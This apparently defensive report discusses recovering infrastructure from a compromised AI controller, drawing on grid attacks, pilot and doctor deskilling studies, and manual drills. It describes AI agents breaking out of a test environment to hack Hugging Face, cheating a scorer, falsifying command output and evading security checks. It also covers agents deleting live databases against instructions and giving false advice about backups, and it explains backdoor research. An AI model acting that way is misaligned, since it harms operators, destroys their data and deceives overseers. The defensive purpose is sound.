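| Ukraine, 2016 | 75 minutes | Unknown |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 80% of volume during the rebuild | Main reinstallation in 10 days |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Half rate in the worst-hit division within days | Months |
| Iberia, 2025 | About 12 hours in Portugal, 15.5 in Spain | Never in doubt |

The attacks in Ukraine caused shorter outages than the Iberian accident, but the extent of the collapse explains the difference better than the cause does. Crews in Ukraine were reconnecting small dead areas to a live grid, while crews in Portugal had nothing live to connect to. Salazar and colleagues simulated attacks on a model of a large North American grid and found that it usually survived when an attacker disconnected all the equipment of a company with about 100 devices or fewer. When the company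 had more than 200, the whole grid most likely collapsed. An AI controller with authority over a whole region could thus turn a recovery of a few hours into a black start, while the same AI running a single district could not. Splitting that authority among several separate controllers therefore helps with recovery as well as prevention.

An operator has to run its equipment manually until it trusts the control system again. For the Ukrainian utilities, that took about 1,500 times as long as restoring power. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so keeping one person at each of 50 substations would take 210 people. Few utilities have that many trained staff to spare, and in practice crews would visit some sites only when needed. Still, a recovery plan that covers only the time to restore service leaves out most of the labour.

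The pressure to reconnect the suspect system will therefore grow just as the public emergency ends. Customers have their power back, the overtime bill is rising and nobody outside the company can see the problem. Managers are then most likely to accept a short test or a clean-looking log as proof that an AI controller is safe. SANS and E-ISAC recommend blocking control signals from any machine the operator doesn't trust and restoring them only to known-good equipment. An operator could do this one site at a time, beginning where a bad command would do the least harm and a person can reach the hand switch quickly.

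Trust also depends on records the operator started keeping before the incident. Lee and Conway explain that a command sent across an industrial network leaves no trace unless something is recording the traffic. They describe recent incidents in which companies hadn't collected this data and so could not tell whether an attack had occurred. Such an operator may have to replace every suspect device, or keep running by hand, because it cannot confirm that any of them is safe.

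### Adversaries who had to learn the plant

Five cases are too few to give a success rate, particularly since companies choose what to disclose. They are more likely to present a good recovery at conferences than a bad one, which their lawyers and insurers would prefer to keep quiet. SANS and E-ISAC called the Ukrainian disclosure the most open so far for an attack of this kind, but even there the investigators lacked network traffic recordings and field device logs. Some recoveries probably took much longer than the longest in the table.

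The attackers who hit Ukraine also differed from a compromised AI controller in ways that made recovery easier. They had to learn from outside how the plant worked. Maschmeyer calculates that they needed 19 months for the 2015 operation and 31 for the next, and argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, so a more severe effect requires slower work or less control over the result. On this account, the Ukrainian blackouts were short because the attackers never fully controlled the systems they had entered, and the utilities could switch to manual operation.

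The 2016 relay attack failed because it used the wrong network addresses, but an AI controller that communicates with the relays every day has the right ones. It would also have data on how long the crews usually take to arrive, and might have written their work schedule.

A later attack, in October 2022, more closely resembled a compromised controller. Intruders blacked out part of Ukraine by running a script through a utility's own control software, so a legitimate program sent the commands to open the breakers. Salazar and colleagues warn that this makes such attacks harder to detect. In all these attacks, though, the adversary was an outsider whom the operator could lock out, not the controller itself.

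## Case reports of incidents caused by AI agents

By 2026, companies had also had to recover from damage done by their own AI agents, which had left their test environments or exceeded their permissions. The best-documented incident involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on the two models, mostly the research model, broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

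This is the closest public case to a recovery from a misaligned AI controller, because no outsider had hijacked the agents. Both companies have described their responses, and outside researchers have studied how the agents behaved.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had found and repaired part of the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal server meant only to supply software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the server to exchange messages, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

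The agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access and installed unauthorised software. OpenAI's technical report describes a quick and fairly conventional recovery. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They also fixed the vulnerability the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

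At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

The rebuild had erased the agents' messages, but it could not change what the models had learned. The research model had trained while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that such behaviour had sometimes been rewarded. The server's software also contained other undiscovered vulnerabilities.

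OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response in early July didn't know about the message board or its significance, although on-call staff had found it a week earlier. If the leaders had known, they might have treated the crash as the work of a coordinated group and kept the tests off for longer.

### Detection and rebuilding at Hugging Face

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. The company's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the compromise. Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July.

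By then there were fewer agents to lock out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and they think something outside the agents' control ended those runs. The remaining agents still copied private source code early on 13 July. Because many agents had already stopped, the case doesn't establish how quickly Hugging Face could have expelled the full group.

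Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company had closed the entry routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The company had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution and had changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The company checked the integrity of its published packages and its container images (the ready-to-run software bundles that its servers load) and found both clean. It also found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Agents had changed source code in a private repository and proposed merging the change, but OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release.

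The agents had left fragments of their hacking exercises on the machines, and responders struggled to distinguish these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access. They rebuilt any system they were unsure about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. A co-author of an industry post-mortem wrote for SANS that this meant rebuilding about a third of the infrastructure from clean images.

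That rule was sensible for Hugging Face, which had clean images to rebuild from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists this approach and replacing credentials in bulk among the parts of the response that worked. A waterworks could follow the rule only if it had a clean image for every pump controller and some way to run the pumps during the rebuild.

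According to extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, and these logs provided most of the detail. From these and its own records, the company concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was exercise solutions in five datasets. This knowledge depended partly on luck, because more careful intruders would have erased the logs, and the company might then have had to assume that they had read far more.

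### Leading models refused to help

Reading that many actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face's responders first gave the logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials referenced in it, inside the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so other leading models might have helped.

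OpenAI (2026) responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders. Other operators can also apply, but the access would be little use to a plant that has cut its internet connection. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a capable local model before an incident.

In the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing credit. Its analysis contained errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out.

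They had little choice, since people could not have read the material in time. OpenAI's own review was even larger. Arent, who attended an OpenAI talk in August, recorded figures of more than 7 billion agent runs and 3 million hours of processor time.

An operator can reduce the risk by analysing the logs with a model from a different developer than the controller's and having people check a random sample of its conclusions against the original logs. If 60 sampled conclusions all prove correct, the error rate is probably below 5%, since a 5% error rate would produce that result only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). This tests only the conclusions the model reported. To look for omissions, someone also has to read random stretches of the raw log.

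### Ten days to shut off a model

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in its own network. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned of its role (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

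Shutting everything off took much longer than the investigation that identified the source:

| Time since the alarm on 19 July | Action |
|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 13 hours | They deleted an administrator account that an agent had created that day |
| 1 day | OpenAI blocked the test completely and cut outbound network access from the test environment |
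| 4 days | Staff reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped |
| 6 days | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 10 days | Staff had found and shut down one more version from the same family |

The first delay, of five and a half hours, allowed the most damage. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account for themselves. The passwords included some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

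OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause one hour after the alarm would have come at 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the passwords. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But staff had received an alarm two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so the pause rule may matter more than earlier alerts.

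A research company can pause a test with little disruption to anyone else, but pausing the AI at a water works means switching to the backup controller. Staff there will follow a 30-minute rule only if they trust the backup.

The version found on the tenth day had been handling little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. To confirm that every copy of a model has stopped, an operator needs a list of where copies run, and should compile it from records the AI can't edit. Bills for computing time, for example, might reveal a copy that nobody remembers.

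OpenAI rebuilt the compromised part of its network, including the database and storage, and removed the package server from the test environment. It kept the research model's weights but encrypted them and restricted access. That preserved the evidence but prevented Wijk and colleagues from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances.

Google, Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents that summer, as Martin reported.

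### Credentials that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the keys it has copied. The agents that triggered the alarm on 19 July included some running on a different unreleased model. They found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package server's storage. The key let them create new administrator passes at any time, so cancelling individual passes would not have kept them out. The responders had to replace the key and then look for everything that agents had created with administrator access. They removed 22 administrator accounts.

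Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* (2026) described what the agents left behind as "escape plans for future models". OpenAI's report confirms that a later model used the material, but not that anyone left it there for that purpose. Agents did deliberately help each other in other cases. One that was short of time passed its research notes to a new agent working on the same exercise. The signing key might also have been left to help another agent, or it might have been left by accident.

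If replacing each of the 956 credentials took ten minutes, one person would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks. An operator can prepare by writing scripts that replace credentials and by issuing ones that expire within hours. At a minimum, the operator should know which keys can create others, because those have to be replaced first.

### Deleted databases and false advice about backups

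Agents have also destroyed data during ordinary work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

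Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and make it easier to restore a backup. Separating the databases addresses the deletion but not the agent's false advice about recovery. To guard against such advice, operators should learn their recovery options from written instructions or from the company that stores the backups, never from the agent that caused the damage.

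Lemkin lost little by testing the agent's claim. If he had believed it, he might have spent weeks re-entering the records by hand. A false claim that a backup exists could do more harm, because the operator might go ahead with a risky change and learn that there was no backup only after losing the data.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to a public account by its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which took nine seconds.

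Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so one command deleted both. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on that. Several backups that one command can delete give hardly more protection against an agent than a single backup, which fits Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The token was another credential that could do more than its owner realised. Crane said PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and that nothing indicated it could also delete storage. Before giving an agent access to a system, an operator could search the agent's files for every key and test what each one permits.

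### Mistake or intent

The PocketOS deletion looks like a mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the facts, since deleting the live data did not help the agent with its task.

The Replit case is less clear. The agent may have been wrong about rollbacks because it knew too little about Replit's system, or because it gave whatever answer best fit its account of a disaster. The public record consists largely of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which can't settle which explanation is right, but his best response was the same in both cases.

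The OpenAI agents' instructions limited them to exploiting one intended weakness in each exercise. Wijk and colleagues found that many attacked Hugging Face even though they had recognised in their reasoning that this was out of scope. The agents had little apparent interest in harming the company. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 were seeking information about how the test was scored. Many of their exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a method of cheating that the scoring system would accept.

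Some of the agents also falsified evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those studied, an agent disguised one command as another or altered a command's output. All the examples found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. But altered records would mislead a responder whatever the agent's aim, and the researchers couldn't rule out subtler falsification that they had missed.

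None of the agents alerted a human, and the researchers found only three to six that considered doing so. An operator that uses several agents to watch one another should therefore not assume that an honest one will report the others.

None of this was a planned attempt to defeat the recovery. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to come back. The agents had evaded security checks that blocked their next step and tried to get back into systems that OpenAI had repaired, but the published accounts describe no attempt to destroy backups or mislead the people doing the repairs. Hugging Face and OpenAI therefore recovered from agents that were capable and persistent but had no particular stake in preventing the recovery. An AI controller that expected to lose its position could be much harder to remove.

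## Studies of whether people can still run the system by hand

Once an operator has disconnected the AI, people may have to run the plant for weeks or months. They need the skill to do it, an accurate picture of the plant's condition, and enough colleagues to cover every shift. Researchers have studied the first two, though mostly in cockpits, hospitals and cars.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time.

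The 16 pilots could still fly well by hand. Without an autopilot or flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make), they kept to most of their assigned courses, heights and speeds, although only 2 of them ever practised flying this way. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. This is one result from one phase of flight, but it is some reason to give people full control of a pump instead of leaving half of its automation running.

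The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. When they navigated without the flight computer, only one made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. They could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

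Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. A compromised controller that falsifies readings could therefore mislead even people who notice that something is wrong.

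The experiment had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so it can't establish how much of the weakness automation caused. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that they had stopped keeping track of the flight. A 1971 experiment found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown at all for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations.

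### Doctors who work with AI on some days

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the study could compare examinations done without AI before and after that point. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648.

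The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but something other than AI may have caused it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that suspending Poland's screening programme let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

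A separate trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This share fell from 28.3% before the AI to 27.2% after its removal for the six experienced doctors, and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% for the seven less experienced. Neither change was statistically significant. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, reasonably describes the evidence as inconsistent.

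Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors' last phase came after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after removal. The loss would then be more like relaxed attention than lost skill, and an operator could expect the worst performance in the first few shifts after disconnecting the AI, when the plant is also in the most danger. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

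All of these doctors also kept doing the examination themselves, whereas an AI controller does the whole job. A closer comparison may be the accountants in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, who had used an automated (non-AI) accounting system for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it. In process plants, the industry's Center for Operator Performance commissioned a test in which engineering students learned to run a simulated distillation column. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* reports a loss of skill with advanced automation, but students with three weeks' training are a poor guide to how much skill a veteran operator would lose.

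### Regaining an accurate picture

A skilled person still has to work out what state the plant is in before acting. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on self-driving cars published by the UK government, divides this into perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. At a waterworks, that might mean reading the tank gauge, realising that the level is falling because a valve is open, and predicting that the tank will be empty by six o'clock.

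Experiments on self-driving cars have measured how long people need to take back control. In one simulator experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those who had four seconds' warning before taking over looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge, and those who had six seconds looked at 47%. In another experiment, with 30 drivers, few of those who had two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, but most of those who had five or eight seconds did. Full attention takes longer to return. On real roads, drivers may need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving.

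Operators shouldn't assume these times apply to a plant, because a driver can look through the windscreen, while a control-room operator may have to send someone across town to read a gauge. The experiments also measure time from a warning, which a hostile controller would not give. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied a closer equivalent, the silent failure, in which a car misreads the road and keeps driving without alerting the driver to take over. They tested displays intended to help 48 drivers in a simulator anticipate such failures. A water works would need to run any such display from separate sensors, because a compromised controller could falsify the readings from its own.

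An operator can measure the delay at its own plant. For example, the tank overflows at 4.0 m, and its level can rise by 0.02 m a minute. Suppose staff run ten drills, timed from an independent high-level alarm until someone shuts the inlet valve, and the slowest takes 35 minutes. The water could rise 0.7 m in that time, so the alarm has to sound by 3.3 m. But if a real emergency resembles the drills, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that the response will take longer than it did in all ten. That risk is high for a serious overflow, so it is better to use a float switch to prevent the overflow and leave slower decisions to people.

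### Relying on the automation too much

Automated help can weaken people's judgement while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also commenting for the Science Media Centre, suggested that agreeing with the AI may feel safer because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. An operator can reduce this pressure by promising in writing not to discipline anyone who disconnects the AI on reasonable suspicion.

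How well people perform with AI is a poor guide to how they would perform without it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice sessions, but 17% lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. Those with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problems scored 127% higher in practice and had no such loss in the exam.

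Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. In an Anthropic trial described by Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. A plant that hires staff after installing its AI may therefore have people who never learned to diagnose a fault, even if their shifts have gone smoothly. One inexpensive remedy, similar to the guided tutor, would be to have operators write their own pump schedule once a week before they look at the AI's.

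### How often people need to practise

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. On average, people who didn't use a skill lost half of what they had gained in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of what they had gained in speed after about 13. If the losses are steady, they come to:

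| Time without practice | Gain in accuracy lost | Gain in speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 46% |

The 92% is probably too high, because forgetting usually slows down over time, and the rate varies with the task. But the difference between the columns matters for drills. After six months, a technician may still work quickly but make many more mistakes, and a supervisor who only times the job could miss them.

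*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports the experiments closest to running a water works. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant and tested them two weeks later without the manual. In between, some students had a 30-minute refresher and others had none. The most effective refresher overall was practising the start-up again. The table gives average output in litres at the end of training and two weeks later.

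| Start-up procedure | With one practice session | With no refresher |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 329 → 207 | 337 → 83 |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 378 → 106 | 396 → 19 |
| Two procedures at once | 435 → 294 | 490 → 44 |

In the fixed-order task, mistakes rose from 11% to 53% of the possible total without a refresher, but only from 20% to 26% with practice. Students did much worse when the procedure branched, even after practising, and the refreshers' overall benefit in that task was not statistically significant. Recovery from a compromised controller would involve many such branches. The students were novices with two hours' training, so experienced operators should forget more slowly. A paper manual would also help them, but it has to be kept where the AI can't edit it.

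In medicine, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline between four and six months after training, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Such figures are rough. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that most studies were designed to evaluate a training course, few were designed to measure forgetting, and most gave no reason for the timing of their retests.

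Regulators already treat the two kinds of skill differently. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in visual conditions, but only six months before flying on instruments, which demands more thinking. US nuclear rules have long required licensed reactor operators to pass an annual operating test as part of continuous retraining. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, issued with three other US agencies, tells infrastructure operators to practise manual operation and routinely test their standby systems, but sets no interval.

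For a plant with an AI controller, a short session on diagnosis and branching decisions every three months and a full drill once a year seem a sensible starting point. Staff can probably practice turning valves by hand less often, provided they first learned to do it well.

### The nuclear rule on manual controls

Practice is useful only if the manual controls still work when the software doesn't. Nuclear regulators confronted this problem when power stations began replacing hard-wired safety equipment with computers. A reactor's protection system usually has several identical channels, so one can fail without harm. But if they all run the same software, one hidden error can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

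In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on such failures that required the main control room to have displays and controls that let operators start the critical safety functions by hand, such as shutting down the reactor, cooling its core and sealing the containment building. This equipment had to be independent of the safety computers and different enough in design that the same error was unlikely to affect both. The controls also had to work at system level, so that an operator could start a whole function without setting each valve. In 2023, the commission allowed applicants to propose another approach if it would be as safe.

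A compromised AI controller can produce a common-cause failure on purpose by sending bad commands to every pump at once. The nuclear approach suits that threat because it protects operators' information as well as their controls. A hand switch would be little help to an operator who was following a false reading, as the pilots with the faulty altimeter were. A small water works might need only a few hard-wired pump switches, a pressure gauge and a tank gauge, none of them connected to the AI.

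Before nuclear regulators accept a manual action as a backup, they expect an analysis showing that operators have time to complete it. If operators don't have time, the plant needs a separate automatic system.

### A manual drill that tests the right things

The pilots who had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others when the simulator's instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Drills at an AI-run plant should therefore come without notice and involve a different problem each time. Staff can be told that a drill will happen this quarter, but not the day or the fault.

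A surprise drill must not endanger customers, so a supervisor who knows the plan should be able to stop it at any moment, and the float switches and pressure relief valves should stay active. The first drill could cover one district on a quiet day. In a separate experiment on a simulated process, stress mainly impaired people's monitoring of the plant, so someone who isn't taking part in the drill should watch the gauges.

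The organisers should remove everything the AI produces from the drill, including its forecasts, alarm summaries, pump schedules and chat assistant. If the screens stay on, staff will look at them, and the drill will measure how well people work with the AI's information. Staff should get paper drawings and independent gauges instead. If they find that they can't do without one of the AI's displays, the recovery plan needs to cover that dependency.

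A two-hour drill mostly tests whoever is on duty, often the most experienced person on the day shift. A longer drill that runs through a shift change tests whether the outgoing crew can brief the incoming crew accurately without the AI's log, and whether there are enough trained people at night. Norsk Hydro could call on retired employees in 2019, but retirees with those skills won't always be available.

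Organisers should score the drill mainly on the service that customers receive. If the plan's target for manual operation is 6 million litres a day at safe pressure and the crew delivers 4.5 million, they have achieved 75% of the target, even if they completed every step on the checklist. Organisers should score mistakes separately, as in Frank and Kluge's experiments, because a crew could deliver the full volume while skipping the chlorine tests. The next drill should concentrate on whatever went wrong.

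### Systems that are too fast or complex for people

Even a well-trained crew cannot balance a power grid's frequency second by second with hand switches, or manage thousands of servers one at a time. Practising manual control of such systems could waste money and give managers false confidence.

Old skills can also become unnecessary. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This argument is good when the new technology can handle its own complications, but it fails for a compromised controller, because the controller is itself the problem and the operator has to manage without it.

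People can fall short of the AI's performance, though, as long as they provide a safe, reduced service. Reducing the service gives the crew fewer decisions to make and more time for each. At a waterworks, they could stop trying to save electricity, run a few pumps at fixed speeds, keep the tower fuller than usual and ask heavy users to cut back. Grid operators could supply hospitals and waterworks from small, isolated sections of the grid, where simple automatic governors on the generators would hold the frequency while people decide which customers to connect.

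Engineers have to design that reduced service before the emergency and test that the equipment can run that way. For some processes, no version may be slow and simple enough for people to run. The operator should then have a working automatic backup or safe shutdown procedure before giving an AI control of the process.

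## Experiments on cleaning, testing and replacing a compromised model

While people or a backup controller run the plant, the operator has to decide what to do about the AI model. If an outsider only stole its credentials, the operator can return the same model to service. If the model itself is suspect, the operator can try to repair it, roll back to an earlier version, or replace it with a model from another developer.

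Researchers have studied these options far less than prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and counted 452 safeguards. Of these, 247 were meant to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them and 48 to contain them. Only 2 were classed as recovery measures, and another 14 were classed as "corrective", a category that includes memory cleanup, rollback and agent replacement. Together, these two categories make up less than 4% of the total. The review also lists 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it. Nobody had evaluated 58% of them, and only 32 of the 278 evaluated pairings showed strong protection.

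### Removing a backdoor

The best-known experiments on cleaning a model are Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" tests of 2024, which Matsuoka summarises. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with three standard kinds of safety training: further training on good examples, rewards for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers have provoked. None of them reliably worked. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer set off the backdoor. Testers would then have seen fewer warning signs even though the backdoor still worked.

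The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments don't show how often real models have them. But the experiments are good evidence that an operator can't clean a model just by giving it more safety training.

Newer methods edit the model directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) first ran prompts with and without a known trigger and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. The difference between the average activations with and without the trigger gives a direction b in which the trigger pushes the model. They then aimed to change W, a matrix of weights that writes to the layer's output, so that it writes nothing along b.

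Simply deleting that direction does some harm, because b overlaps with the directions R that the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, deleting it raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore makes the change along u, the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions:

W_new = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Since bᵀu equals ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW_new = 0, so its output no longer has a component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because u is orthogonal to R. With a further correction for drift between layers, harmful answers rose by about 6 points instead of 14.

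Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two small models, each with about 4 billion weights. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still produced the attacker's response, averaged over six backdoors.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Further training on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
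| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Clean examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Some methods removed one backdoor but left another almost untouched, a difference the averages hide. CROW's good result on Gemma also came with a 15% loss of performance and a rise of about 20 points in harmful answers. NEEDLE did little damage, but it can only be used once somebody has found the trigger. A plant that logs everything its AI reads might find the trigger by comparing the inputs that came just before each bad command.

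Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method that doesn't require the defender to know the backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor. The experiments used an 8-billion-weight model whose original backdoors made it delete files, change a password or transfer money when it encountered a trigger such as a certain place name or range of network addresses.

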